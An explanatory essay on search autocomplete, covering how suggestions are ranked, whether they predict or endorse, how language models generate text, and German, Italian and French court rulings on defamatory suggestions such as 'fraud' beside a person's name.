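# Predicting and endorsing in search autocomplete and other suggestion systems

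## How autocomplete works, and the difference between predicting and endorsing

Autocomplete is a feature of search engines, phone keyboards and email programs that offers text before the user has written it. When a user types a few letters into a search engine, a list of possible searches opens below the box. The typed letters are the *prefix*, and each line of the list is a *suggestion*. In *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) put the suggested part in square brackets after the prefix, so information [technology] means that a user typed "information" and saw the suggestion "information technology".

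Autocomplete is older than the web. Text editors and command shells have completed words for about half a century, and some early designers wanted to help people with physical disabilities type faster, according to *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval* (Cai and de Rijke, 2016). Vanderheiden and Kelso found in 1987 that the effort of scanning a list of suggestions often cancelled out the benefit of the saved keystrokes. Google put the feature on the web in December 2004 as Google Suggest, a side project of the engineer Kevin Gibbs. By 2018 Google estimated that autocomplete cut typing by about 25 percent.

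A suggestion can be a good guess and still cause harm. People have sued because a search engine completed their names with words like "fraud", and Google has answered that users' own searches produced the words. How good that answer is depends on whether a company showing a suggestion is only *predicting*, which means estimating what someone will probably write next, or is *endorsing* the text, which means presenting it on its own account as true, acceptable or worth following. Both look the same on screen, so the difference has to come from how the system works and how people read the suggestion.

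### From keystroke to suggestion

Before anyone types, engineers build a database of candidate suggestions from the search engine's *query log*, the record of past searches. According to *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion* (Bar-Yossef and Kraus, 2011), large search engines extract their most frequent queries, while smaller ones without enough traffic take prominent phrases from the documents they search. The database is usually a prefix tree, in which each typed letter leads down one branch. The engine can then find every query that begins with "am" without reading the rest, which matters because the list has to appear between two keystrokes.

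Once the user starts typing, the engine collects candidate queries that match the prefix. Basic versions accept only queries that begin with exactly those letters, while more advanced ones also match in the middle of a query (from "ob" to "barack obama") or correct misspellings. The engine then ranks the candidates, usually starting with their popularity. When Bar-Yossef and Kraus typed "am" into Bing, the top suggestions were "amazon" and "american express". A user who wanted "american presidents" had to type fourteen characters before it ranked first.

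The system then reorders the suggestions using further signals, such as time. *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (Verma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Walmart's shopping search handled the prefix "memo" a week before the American holiday Memorial Day. Adding a seasonal signal moved "memorial day flowers" from fourth place, behind three memory foam products, to first. Place and language also matter. In 2020, Google gave the example of "driving test", which brings up different towns in California and Ontario, and the Canadian spelling "centre" in Ontario. The user's past searches can also move a suggestion up. Bar-Yossef and Kraus point out that someone who types "am" just after looking up Richard Nixon is more likely to want American presidents than Amazon.

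Finally, a filter removes candidates that break the company's rules, and the engine displays the rest. In 2018, Google typically showed up to ten suggestions on a desktop and up to five on a phone.

### The simplest ranking rule, and what it measures

Bar-Yossef and Kraus call the standard method MostPopularCompletion. For a prefix p and a candidate query q, it amounts to a fraction:

P(q | p) = (number of times q occurs in the log) / (number of times any query beginning with p occurs in the log)

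The engine shows the candidates with the highest values. Cai and de Rijke instead divide by the count of all queries in the log, which gives the same order because every candidate for a prefix has the same denominator. Dividing by the count of the prefix's own queries makes the values add up to one, so each can be read as a probability. The method assumes that people will keep searching as they did in the past.

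In an invented example, the log holds 1,000 searches that begin with the name "Jan Muster" and continue with another word. Of these, 500 add "photographer", 300 add "fraud" and 200 add "berlin". The rule gives "photographer" 50%, "fraud" 30% and "berlin" 20%, and the engine lists them in that order.

We can easily test the 30% figure by counting how many of the next 1,000 people who type the name and continue with another word go on to "fraud". If the number is close to 300, the prediction was correct. This test doesn't require anyone to look into Muster's business affairs.

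For the same reason, the 30% does not show that Muster committed fraud. Some of the 300 may have heard a rumour and want to know whether it is true. Others may be reporters, clients checking him before they sign a contract, or people looking for a different Jan Muster. Muster may also have been the victim of a fraud. The log would show the same query in every case. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) observes that harmful completions arise when ordinary users try to expose or confirm rumours. Hazen and colleagues add that a search company may not know why a query is frequent, since a high count can also come from people trying to manipulate the suggestions.

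The search log can be used to estimate how likely a person is to type "fraud" after typing Muster's name. The damaging claim is about how likely Muster is to be a fraudster, and the number of searches is evidence for that only if true accusations attract more searches than false ones. Suppose they don't, and that one such rumour in ten is true. Then someone who sees that 30% of searches for the name include "fraud" learns that there is a rumour, but should still put the chance that it is true at 10%, and should do the same if the share rose to 60%.

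Recency makes this worse, because it ties the ranking to the news. Suppose the engine ranks by the number of searches it expects tomorrow. Searches for "jan muster photographer" hold steady at 50 a day. Searches for "jan muster fraud" have been running at 20 a day until a newspaper story brings in 300. Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest forecasting methods in Cai and de Rijke's survey, computes

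tomorrow's forecast = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × the earlier smoothed count

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight today gets. With λ at 0.5, the forecast for "fraud" is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 20 = 160, more than three times the figure for "photographer", and the accusation moves to the top of the list. The newspaper story may be wrong from beginning to end and the forecast may still be excellent.

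Users don't see how many searches are behind a suggestion. "Fraud" in second place looks the same whether it makes up 30% of searches for a name or 3%, and whether the log holds 1,000 searches for that name or 12. Names that few people search for are the most exposed, because a handful of queries can fill the list. Hazen and colleagues say that rare prefixes in general are more prone to errors and manipulation because they have few competing queries.

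### Four ways to read a suggestion

Someone who sees jan muster [fraud] could take it as a report of what other people typed, a guess at what this user wants, a recommendation to run the search, or an assertion that Muster is a fraud. Only the last two are endorsements. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Philosophers of language have long noted that the same sentence can be used to perform different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Instead of relying on the wording, one can ask what evidence would bear on each reading.

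The evidence for the **report** reading is the query log. It matters both how often a query occurs and how many different people submitted it, since one person with a script can submit it a thousand times. Outsiders rarely see the logs, so researchers sometimes infer searches from suggestions instead. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) treats suggestions as an approximate picture of what people want to know, while acknowledging earlier findings that deliberate searches can manipulate them. The scale of manipulation appears to be modest overall. Hazen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.5% of suggestions, across 14 million common prefixes, show signs of it. A larger problem for the report reading is that Google partly rejects it. Google writes on its help page that autocomplete reflects real searches but does not simply display the most common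 ones, and it refers anyone researching popularity to a separate tool, Google Trends. Google also reorders suggestions for place and time and removes some entries, so the list is at best an edited report of what people search for.

To judge a suggestion as a **guess**, researchers compare it with what the user goes on to enter. Bar-Yossef and Kraus count a suggestion as a "hit" if it equals the query the user was about to type. Researchers commonly give a list of suggestions a score of 1 if the hit comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on, then average the scores over many searches. Autocomplete scores rather poorly on this measure when the user has typed only a little. Hiemstra built a system on 3.3 million distinct queries from a 2006 log of the AOL search engine and tested it on 952 later queries. Its average score was 0.135 after three characters and 0.271 after the first word.

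Hiemstra's experiment also shows that a suggestion can be a good guess at what the user wants without being a record of what anyone searched for. A second version of the system used no searches and took its suggestions from anchor texts, the clickable words of links on web pages. After two typed words, it scored 0.415, against 0.354 for the version built on the search log.

Whether a suggestion is a recommendation depends on what its makers are trying to achieve, and Google has described its aim in two ways. *I've got a suggestion* (Gibbs, 2004), the launch post, presented the feature as a time-saver and a playground where users could "learn about things you haven't dreamt of". The second purpose is hard to reconcile with pure prediction, because people aren't about to type searches they have never thought of. In 2018, Google insisted on the word "predictions" and wrote that the feature was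 designed to complete intended searches, "not to suggest new types of searches to be performed".

The quantity engineers optimise is better evidence of whether a system predicts or endorses than its stated aim. If they tune the ranking only to guess the user's query correctly, the suggestions are predictions. Shops tune for more than that. Verma and colleagues describe how Walmart's system selects candidates using a forecast of how often a query will lead to clicks and to products in the shopping cart. The team judged the seasonal signal partly by its effect on sales. The seller has an interest in which search the shopper runs, though the shopper may well be happy with the result.

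Removing suggestions also weakens a company's claim that it does not endorse the ones it shows. A search engine that displayed every likely completion could say that it passed no judgement on any of them. Once the company withholds some because they are hateful or dangerous, users have some reason to think that the rest have met a standard. How much they can conclude depends on the standard. A filter for hateful language does not check whether Jan Muster committed fraud, so users are not justified in inferring from the filter that the accusation is true.

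For the **assertion**, whether the display amounts to a claim about Muster is a separate question from whether that claim is true. Court records or testimony from defrauded clients bear on its truth, but the query log hardly does, for the reasons given above. Whether the display amounts to a claim depends on its form and its audience. A full sentence such as jan muster [is a fraud] looks more like a statement than the bare word does. It also matters where ordinary users believe suggestions come from and whether they think somebody has checked them. Google says that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", though it concedes in the same sentence that people might perceive them that way. The disclaimer accurately describes how the system works, but it doesn't settle whether the display amounts to a claim, because a speaker cannot always decide alone how others will reasonably understand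 the words.

Hazen and colleagues give the example of the suggestion "garlic [cures cancer]", which can be a good prediction but a bad recommendation. It correctly predicts the query of a user who believes this and was about to type it, and it may also accurately reflect what others typed. But the claim is false, and recommending it could send a sick person to the wrong websites. Improving the prediction would not help, because the suggestion already matches what the user was going to type.

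### Language models: from picking to composing

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT also begin as predictors of text. A *next-token predictor* is a model that has learned to give a probability to each possible next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. If the text so far consists of the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes

P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

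for every token xₜ in its vocabulary. To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the steps. If a model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.3 after "Jan Muster is a", and then gives "fraudster" 0.5, the two words together have a probability of 0.15.

During training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.2 if it gave it 0.3. This stage produces a *base model*, which only continues text. If it receives a question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, because both occur in its training text.

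Developers turn a base model into a *chat model* by training it further. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good replies with the same penalty as before. They then use preference training, in which people or other models judge which of several replies is better, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the better ones more probable. The chat model still produces one token at a time with the formula above, but its probabilities now reflect both how a text from the training data would continue and what the judges thought an assistant ought to write.

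Language models differ from autocomplete first in where their words come from. Classic autocomplete picks from queries that people have entered, while a language model composes new sentences that nobody may ever have written. The defence that others typed the words first is therefore much weaker for a language model, even if every phrase in its output has some precedent in the training data. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Google also completes single words and phrases, partly from word patterns across the web. Still, people have generally searched for what a classic suggestion shows, and one could in principle count them.

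Newer suggestion systems also use language models, so the two kinds of prediction have begun to merge. *LocalSUG* (2026) describes a model that writes search suggestions for local services. In its developers' month-long test on 10% of live traffic, searches that returned no results fell by about 4%. *AIGQ* (2026) describes an online shopping system that suggests queries before the user has begun to search. Because these queries don't complete anything the user has typed, they are hard to describe as anything but recommendations.

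In *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, compare a conventional system that ranks logged queries with a model that writes the whole list of suggestions for a mobile app search, drawing on logged queries and the app catalogue. The model offered at least one suggestion for 93.0% of prefixes, weighted by traffic, against 84.6% for the conventional system. However, the share of lists with at least one unsafe suggestion rose from 0.37% to 0.65%. That share was 1.01% with supervised fine-tuning alone, before preference training reduced it.

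The team trained the model for six objectives at once, including relevance, safety and the likelihood that a suggestion leads to a click or a download. In one of their examples, a user types "i feel deep depression" and the system suggests searches for mental health support and crisis hotlines. The designers wanted a person in that state to see those searches, whether or not they were the most likely continuations.

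## The German ruling of 2013 on "Scientology" and "fraud"

A leading German case on autocomplete concerns a businessman whom the courts call R.S. He had founded and chaired a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing. In May 2010 he noticed that typing his full name into Google's German search engine brought up the suggestions "r.s. scientology" and "r.s. betrug" (fraud).

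R.S. and the company sued Google. They said that he had no connection with Scientology and had committed no fraud, that nobody had opened an investigation against him, and that no search result linked him to either word. "Scientology" was a damaging word too. Jordans (2013) explained for the Associated Press in *German court orders changes to Google search hints* that German domestic intelligence had long watched the organisation's German branch over worries that its work conflicts with the constitution. Scientology rejects those worries.

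Two Cologne courts dismissed the claim, in October 2011 and May 2012. On 14 May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest court for civil cases, overturned the second dismissal in its *Google "Autocomplete"* ruling (VI ZR 269/12). The judges agreed with R.S. that the suggestions were Google's own content and conveyed a damaging statement about him. But they held that Google, in principle, had to act only once it knew of the violation.

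R.S. relied on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution and which protects reputation, among other things. Companies have a version of this right. He and the company asked for an injunction and their legal costs, and he also asked for compensation.

### Why the Cologne courts dismissed the claim

The Cologne appeal court thought a reasonable average user would take the suggestions only as a report that earlier users had searched for these combinations, or that the words appeared in linked pages written by others. That report was true, so R.S. had to put up with it. The judges doubted whether "Scientology" or "fraud" beside a name had any definite meaning, but left the question open because they thought users would not take the pairing as a statement by Google in any case.

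The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understood the suggestions and asked the court to commission an expert opinion poll. The survey did not change the judges' minds. They refused the poll, saying that they belonged to the audience themselves and could judge what an average user would think.

Other German judges had sided with Google. *Rufmord 2.0* (2012), an article in the trade magazine *Website Boosting*, describes how the Munich appeal court dismissed an online business directory's claim over the suggestions "fraud" and "rip-off".

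### From "others searched for this" to "there is a connection"

The BGH also asked what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take the words to mean, but it began with why people use autocomplete. They are searching an "ocean of data", and Google designs its suggestions to be useful to them because a useful search engine attracts the large audience its business customers want. The program shows the combinations that people have entered most often, rather than arbitrary words that happen to produce results. Google expects frequent combinations to help the next user because they reflect real connections between the words, and in practice they often do. Users therefore expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, or at least think it possible that it does.

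From this the judges concluded that the two suggestions stated a factual connection between R.S. and Scientology or fraud. They did not accept that the words were too vague to mean anything. An ordinary reader may not have the legal definition of fraud in mind, but will at least think of cheating someone in a morally blameworthy way. Media coverage had given the public definite ideas about Scientology, so a link to it was meaningful without further explanation.

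The weakest step in this argument is from expecting a connection to being told of one. A user who thinks a connection is possible has a reason to look further but has not been told that it exists. Frequent combinations can also be useful when they reflect only a rumour, because a user may want to rule it out.

Still, the Cologne court's reading overlooked that Google offers its suggestions as help, not as search statistics. People who are offered help tend to assume that it is relevant. A good survey could measure how many users go further and believe the accusation, but the BGH reversed the Cologne court's answer without relying on one.

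### Whose content it is

Jordans reported that Google responded to the ruling by saying autocomplete merely reflects what other users have searched for. The BGH had considered that point and held that the suggestions came directly from Google, because Google had written the program, used it to evaluate what people searched for, and offered the results to other users. In the judges' view, the search engine, not a third party, connected the words.

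That last point is open to an objection, since users had presumably typed the name and "fraud" together before Google showed the pair to anyone. A better reason for calling the suggestion Google's own is that Google alone decides to show it to strangers who have typed no more than R.S.'s name. The words can damage his reputation only when Google does this, because people who type a query into a search box tell the public nothing about him.

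The classification mattered because the Telemedia Act, then the German statute on online services, made companies fully responsible under the general law for their own information but limited their responsibility for transmitting, caching or storing information from others. Google could not use those limits for its suggestions. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2016), took the same view under Austrian law, holding that suggestions are the operator's own content and that the operator must answer for the algorithm it developed.

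The BGH then weighed R.S.'s reputation against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. It acknowledged that the feature benefits users as well as Google. The deciding factor was that the suggestions were untrue, because nobody has to tolerate false statements of fact. No court had established that they were untrue, but at that stage of the case the judges had to take R.S.'s account as correct.

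### Why the duty begins with a complaint

The BGH nevertheless stopped short of full liability. Developing and running the software was a lawful business that the constitution protects, and Google had not designed it to spread falsehoods about particular people. Defamatory combinations arise only when users search in a certain way. The judges therefore held that Google was at fault only for an omission, the failure to take sufficient precautions against suggestions that violate people's rights.

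Someone who fails to prevent a harm is responsible only if they could have prevented it and could reasonably have been expected to. The judges did not think it reasonable to expect a search engine to check every suggestion in advance, because this would make a feature meant for quick searching impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. They accepted that filters might be necessary and feasible for some material, such as child pornography, but no filter could prevent every conceivable violation of personality rights. The rule is therefore *liability after notice*, under which the duty to check begins, in principle, when the operator learns of a violation. If the affected person reports one, the operator must also prevent such violations in future.

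A filter can recognise the word "fraud" in jan muster [fraud], but it can't determine whether the accusation is true. Muster knows whether it is, and he can write to Google, which can then check that suggestion instead of investigating everyone whose name people search for.

### Google's own content, but a host's liability

If the suggestion is Google's own content, it is hard to see why Google should benefit from a limit on liability that courts developed for other people's content. German law distinguishes between direct and indirect infringers. The Munich district court defined both in LG München I (2026), where it declined to extend the 2013 ruling to AI-written answers. A *direct infringer* causes the violation by its own conduct. An *indirect infringer* willingly contributes to the violation, for instance by supporting or exploiting someone else's conduct, although it had the legal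 power to prevent the violation. An indirect infringer is liable only if it has breached a duty to check.

In 2013 the BGH attributed the suggestions to Google directly. But it took the duty to check from its own 2011 ruling about a company that hosted a blog, where somebody else had written the offending statement. Critics said that this contradicted the finding that the suggestions were Google's own.

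They have a point. The judges noted that a claimant can get an injunction without showing that the infringer was at fault or knew the relevant facts, but a few paragraphs later they used blame to decide when Google's duty begins.

Calling the fault an omission doesn't solve the problem either, because almost any automated publication can be described that way. If a newspaper let a program select and print readers' messages, its publisher could also say that building the program was lawful and that the only mistake was not checking the output. Few people would accept that as a reason to hold the newspaper responsible only after a complaint.

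A better defence of the ruling separates whose content the suggestions are from what Google could have known about them. WILMAP's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12* (2013), an entry in a Stanford database of court decisions, calls Google a "creator of content" but still explains the limit on its liability by the fact that user behaviour creates the danger. Before anyone complains, a search engine, like a blog host, handles more statements than it can investigate and doesn't know which are false. On this view, Google cannot escape responsibility by pointing to its users, but it doesn't have to act on false statements it doesn't know about.

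This makes the ruling coherent, but it leaves open whether Google should be excused from investigating its suggestions because there are too many, when Google chose to show that many. The judges answered that the feature is lawful and useful, so the law should not make it unworkable. That answer is more persuasive the more users would lose if Google showed fewer suggestions.

The judges also did not discuss the cruder precaution of never showing words for crimes after a person's name. A program could do this without knowing anything about the person, though it would hide accurate suggestions about convicted fraudsters along with false ones about R.S. But the BGH's test depends on what is possible and reasonable, which may change as filters improve.

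### The same complaint, with two results

The BGH sent the case back to Cologne because nobody had yet examined whether Google had breached its duty to check. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries*, reports that R.S. had emailed Google on 4 May 2010 asking it to delete the "Scientology" suggestion. Google replied on 13 May that suggestions were created automatically and that it could not meet individual requests to remove or change them. Raab also reports that on 8 April 2014 the Cologne appeal court held that Google had breached its duty, and the court prohibited the suggestion.

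The claim over "fraud" failed because, in the court's view, Google had done what the law required by removing that suggestion quickly. R.S. received no compensation for either suggestion because the judges did not consider Google seriously at fault.

Both suggestions had stopped appearing by then. R.S. and his company had obtained a provisional order against them on 12 May 2010, and according to the BGH, the suggestions no longer appeared after Google's German contact received the order on 27 May. The parties kept litigating for four years because Google had refused to accept the order as final.

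The two suggestions came from the same program and appeared beside the same name, and "fraud" was arguably the worse accusation. The legal outcomes differed because Google had responded differently to complaints about them. When a company is liable only after notice, a court may agree that a suggestion was false and damaging and still find the company not liable. The person named then gets no compensation from the company for harm done before the complaint.

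### What a complaint has to contain, and what it achieves

Jordans noted Google's point that the BGH had not ordered it to switch off autocomplete or check all suggestions in advance. If Google disagreed with a complaint, the dispute could go to court. In practice, Google often had little reason to disagree, because keeping a disputed suggestion risked a lawsuit and deleting it only removed one line from a list.

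In *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function*, the German law firm LHR says that it reported suggestions for several clients shortly after the ruling and that Google deleted terms at its request. In a later case, LHR represented an entrepreneur who had complained about suggestions beside a search term. Google had made changes, but the suggestions reappeared if a user typed the letter "b" after the first word. The Cologne district court held that this was still unlawful. The engine looks up candidates separately for every prefix, so blocking a suggestion after one prefix does not necessarily block it after a longer one.

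German courts ask more of people who complain about search results, which link to pages that others have written. According to LG München I, the BGH held in 2018 that a search engine has to act on such a result only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Meyer and Rempe (2024), in *Aktuelle Rechtsentwicklungen bei Suchmaschinen im Jahre 2023*, describe a similar rule for people who use data protection law to have a page removed from the results. They must supply evidence that the information is obviously wrong, and the search engine does not have to investigate for them. The BGH feared that search engines would otherwise remove pages of public interest to avoid the work.

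The same worry applies to suggestions. The wording of the 2013 ruling does not require the violation to be obvious, so a real fraudster can also complain, and Google may find it cheaper to remove the suggestion than to investigate. But the public loses less than when a search result is deleted, because the pages about the fraud remain in the index and anyone who already suspects fraud can type the word.

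Meyer and Rempe add that the notice-and-removal procedure is now part of Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article protects companies that store information for others. If suggestions are the operator's own content, as the German and Austrian courts have held, the operator will find it hard to rely on this protection. Its liability is then limited mainly by the balancing that the BGH carried out in 2013.

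### Bettina Wulff, and how much one word can mean

While R.S.'s case was before the BGH, Bettina Wulff, the wife of the former German president Christian Wulff, was also suing Google in Hamburg. She objected to 43 suggestions that appeared with her name, including "escort" and "prostitute". In January 2015 Google deleted the suggestions and the parties settled, so the court did not rule on whether the suggestions were defamatory.

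Her lawsuit probably made the rumour better known, since many people first heard about the suggestions from the news coverage. Such coverage can also push a suggestion up the list, as in the example of the newspaper story about Muster. A private notice to the company avoids this publicity, which is a practical advantage of the BGH's rule.

On the facts that the BGH assumed, R.S. had no factual connection with either word, so a statement that he had one was false. Cases where the person does have some connection are harder. A fraud victim, a lawyer who prosecutes fraudsters and a suspect who later turns out to be innocent all have a factual connection with fraud. If the suggestion means only that such a connection exists, it is true of each of them, although some readers will conclude that the person is a cheat. A court could protect them by deciding that the suggestion means "he committed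 fraud", but a single word beside a name is weak evidence for such a specific reading.

German claimants have also lost since 2013. *OLG Frankfurt* (2023), a notice in the law journal *Computer und Recht*, reports that the Frankfurt appeal court refused an injunction over Google's autocomplete. Under the BGH's approach, courts can refuse an injunction even when a suggestion is unpleasant, because the looser the connection users infer from a word, the harder it is to disprove.

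## Rulings in Italy, France, Japan, Hong Kong and Australia

Courts outside Germany had been ruling on autocomplete since at least 2009. Karapapa and Borghi (2015), in *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, counted more than 25 cases in over ten jurisdictions and found no settled trend. Google usually argued, as it did in Germany, that a program had collected the words from users' searches. Judges, sometimes within a single court, disagreed about whose words the suggestions were, what they meant, and whether it mattered that nobody at Google had intended any accusation.

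### Milan: Google chose the system

A financial entrepreneur whom the court calls A.B. ran training courses and advertised them mainly online. When people typed his name into Google, the suggestions included "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (con man). Many of his courses dealt with trading, so a customer who typed his name and the first two letters of "trading" saw these suggestions too. His lawyer reported them to Google, which did not remove them.

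In January 2011 a Milan judge ordered Google to remove the pairing and set a penalty for each day of delay. Two months later a panel of the same court, the Tribunale di Milano (2011), rejected Google's challenge to the order. Computerworld, in *Google guilty of defamation, Italian court rules* (2011), reported that Google also had to pay €3,800 in costs and damages.

Google had described itself as a neutral host. Under the EU's rules on electronic commerce, a company that stores information for others is not responsible for it unless it knows the information is illegal. The panel agreed that Google was a host and accepted its account of how the software counts searches. But A.B. was complaining about a pairing of words, not about anything Google stored for others, and the panel attributed that pairing to Google because Google had designed the system and chosen to use it. The choice had a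 commercial purpose, since easier searching attracts people to the search engine. IPKat (2013), a blog on intellectual property law, summarised this as treating Google as tantamount to a content provider, which goes a little further than the panel did.

The Milan judges held Google responsible for choosing a system that repeats popular word pairings to other users, so, unlike the BGH, they did not have to deny that users had connected the words first.

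Google designed the systems that produce both search results and suggestions, but a search result shows what somebody else has published and links to it. Both sides agreed that the pages behind these two suggestions contained nothing offensive about A.B.

Google argued that this fact helped its case, because anyone who followed the suggestion would see that there was nothing to it. The panel replied that people must select the suggestion to find this out, and that those with no particular interest in A.B. never will, so they are left with an immediate doubt about his honesty. Google had relied on an experienced user who knows how to weigh up a search string, but the panel thought such users were a minority. It based this on common experience, as the Cologne judges had when they reached the opposite conclusion about German users.

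The panel considered it irrelevant that Google had not intended any harm. It also dismissed the objection that no program can separate good words from bad ones, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A.B. wanted Google to remove one pairing after he had complained about it, not to build a filter. Afterwards a Google representative told Softpedia (2011) that the company should not be liable for terms "predicted by computer algorithms based on searches from previous users". That description is correct, but the panel had already accepted it and still held Google liable.

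### Italian courts change their minds

On 25 March 2013 the Milan court reached the opposite result. A man and an organisation bearing his name had sued over the suggestions "setta" (sect), "plagio" (brainwashing) and "truffa". According to WILMap's *Paoletti et all v. Google, 68306/12*, the court now thought Google did not structure, organise or influence the suggestions, and only analysed their popularity. It classified autocomplete as caching, which means storing material briefly and automatically while passing it on.

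The label matters because EU law requires a host to act once it knows that material is illegal, while a company that only caches can wait until the original has disappeared or an authority orders removal. Under the caching rule, the letter from A.B.'s lawyer would not have obliged Google to act.

Two months later, in an order of 23 May 2013 that Karapapa and Borghi describe, the Milan court changed its position again. It called autocomplete "active hosting", a category between supplying content and storing it passively, and denied Google the protection for hosts. The court also thought that whether words were defamatory could depend on the name beside them. "Sect" and "brainwashing" conveyed no definite idea next to a private person's name, but when they appeared next to a foundation's name, they immediately conveyed that the foundation was a sect.

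This distinction is sensible because a person cannot be a sect, so readers have to guess whether the man is a member, a victim or a critic of one. It also gives courts a way to decide cases in which the claimant has some connection with the word, by asking whether the name and word together form a complete accusation.

In 2012 a court in Pinerolo, near Turin, considered search suggestions that added "arrestato" (under arrest) and "indagato" (under investigation) to the claimant's name. Neither was true. The judge held that a string of words in a search box is closer to asking whether someone has been arrested than to stating that he has. A question can defame someone only if it is rhetorical or malicious, and the judge found that this one was neither. The judge also reasoned that even inexperienced users would learn from the results that the man was not under arrest or investigation.

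The comparison fits how people use a search box, but the person reading the suggestion has not asked this question and may not have thought of it until Google displayed it. A stranger who hears someone ask whether Jan Muster has been arrested will usually assume there is a reason for asking. The Milan panel's point about people who never open the results also applies here.

### France: early losses and a reversal

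The first French rulings resembled the one in Milan. In 2009 the Paris commercial court heard a complaint from Direct Energie because Google suggested "arnaque" (scam) first in a list of ten when users typed the company's name. Karapapa and Borghi report that the judges found this raised at least a suspicion of questionable business conduct. The word's position was more striking because the list was not alphabetical and the top search result did not contain the word. The judges considered that Google was taking part in a campaign against the company, even if involuntarily, and that the request to remove the word was proportionate.

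In September 2010 another Paris court found Google and its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, liable for defaming a man who had a three-year suspended sentence for corrupting a minor. Google had suggested "rapist", "Satanist" and "prison" for his name, according to Inforrm's *Google found liable for defamation by French court* (2010). Google again said that an automated system had produced the suggestions. The judges doubted that the algorithm was neutral, partly because Yahoo suggested completely different words for the same name. That is weak evidence, since two search engines with different users can both count searches accurately and still produce different lists.

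They had a better argument in what Karapapa and Borghi call a "snowball effect". People select a striking suggestion out of curiosity, and their searches help to keep it on the list. Suppose that 1,000 people a day type Jan Muster's name and that 2% of them choose "fraud" only because they saw it. The log gains 20 searches a day that nobody had planned to make. To that extent, Google is reporting searches that its own suggestions produced rather than searches people made independently.

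A dispute over insult that reached France's highest civil court began on 28 October 2010, when the company Lyonnaise de Garantie complained to Google that typing its name brought up "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" (crook). Google answered such complaints by saying that an automated system had produced the suggestions. On 7 December a bailiff typed "lyonnaise de g" and found the phrase still in third place on Google's sites for six countries.

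The company sued for public insult under the French press law of 1881, asking for €50,000, and won an order for removal and one euro in damages. The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld the judgment in December 2011 in *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011). Google argued that the press law applies only to expressions of human thought and that a computer process had produced the phrase. The judges replied that Google's business is to circulate human thoughts and that algorithms are only its means of organising and presenting them. They added that Google already kept pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions off the list, so human intervention was possible, and that Google had known about "escroc" since the October complaint.

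On the same day, the same court cleared Google in the case of the man with the suspended sentence. The country's highest civil court upheld that decision in February 2013. The higher court accepted that the words were defamatory if taken literally, but said that judges assessing intent must consider the words' function, which is to help people reach websites on the subject.

On 19 June 2013 the Cour de cassation (2013) also overturned the Lyonnaise judgment. It held that the pairing came from a purely automatic process with random results, so the operator did not intend to make the statement or to give the words any meaning beyond placing them side by side as a search aid. The court sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles and ordered the company to pay the costs.

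The judges gave their reasons in one sentence, which closely follows one of Google's grounds of appeal. Karapapa and Borghi attribute a longer argument to the judges, including the claims that Google's filters are irrelevant and that a displayed suggestion has no intrinsic meaning. But those claims come from the grounds that Google's lawyers submitted, which the court printed as an annex.

"Random" is plainly the wrong word, because Google had told the court that its algorithm finds the most frequent queries, and the bailiff saw the same suggestion that the complaining company had reported six weeks earlier. "Automatic" is correct, but that means only that nobody at Google meant to call the company a crook when the phrase first appeared. After 28 October, Google knew about the phrase and continued to show it. The Paris judges had relied on that knowledge, but the higher court did not mention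 it in its reasons.

A more limited defence of the ruling is that insult is an offence under the press law, so judges should be reluctant to find it where nobody chose the words. This defence does not rule out other kinds of liability. In October 2013 a Paris court heard a claim from a man and his company over "escroc" and "secte" (sect). The court accepted that rules made for human thinking do not fit machine output, but found Google negligent under the civil code. Google's help page had led users to expect a real connection by describing its searches as related to the subject, and had not warned them that the suggestions could be wrong.

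The same judges refused to let Google rely on freedom of expression, because the European Convention on Human Rights gives that freedom to persons, not to the automated functioning of a search engine. Karapapa and Borghi object that this overlooks users' right to receive information. The judges were still at least consistent, because if Google expresses nothing through its suggestions, it can hardly claim that removing one restricts its expression.

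Data protection law lets a claimant challenge a suggestion without showing that it is false or that it states anything. In 2010 a court in Montpellier ordered Google to stop pairing a woman's name with the title of an adult film in which she had appeared when she was young. The suggestion was accurate, but French law allowed her to object to the processing of her personal data, and the judges considered this use of it disproportionate. Karapapa and Borghi expected such claims to multiply after 2014, when the EU's highest court held that search engines are responsible for the personal data in their results.

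### Suggestions that led to pirated music

A year before it decided the Lyonnaise case, the same chamber of the French court considered the effects of suggestions instead of their meaning. The SNEP, which represents French record companies, had asked a bailiff to check Google's suggestions in February and March 2010. When people typed the name of a performer, a song or an album, Google regularly added "Torrent", "Megaupload" or "Rapidshare". Torrent is a system for exchanging files, and the other two were sites that stored them. Users could download recordings through them without permission from the performers or producers.

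The Paris appeal court dismissed the SNEP's request to have the words removed. The judges said that the three services also had legal uses, and that nobody infringed copyright until a user decided to visit one and download a protected recording. Removing the words would only make the services harder to find for people who did not know about them yet.

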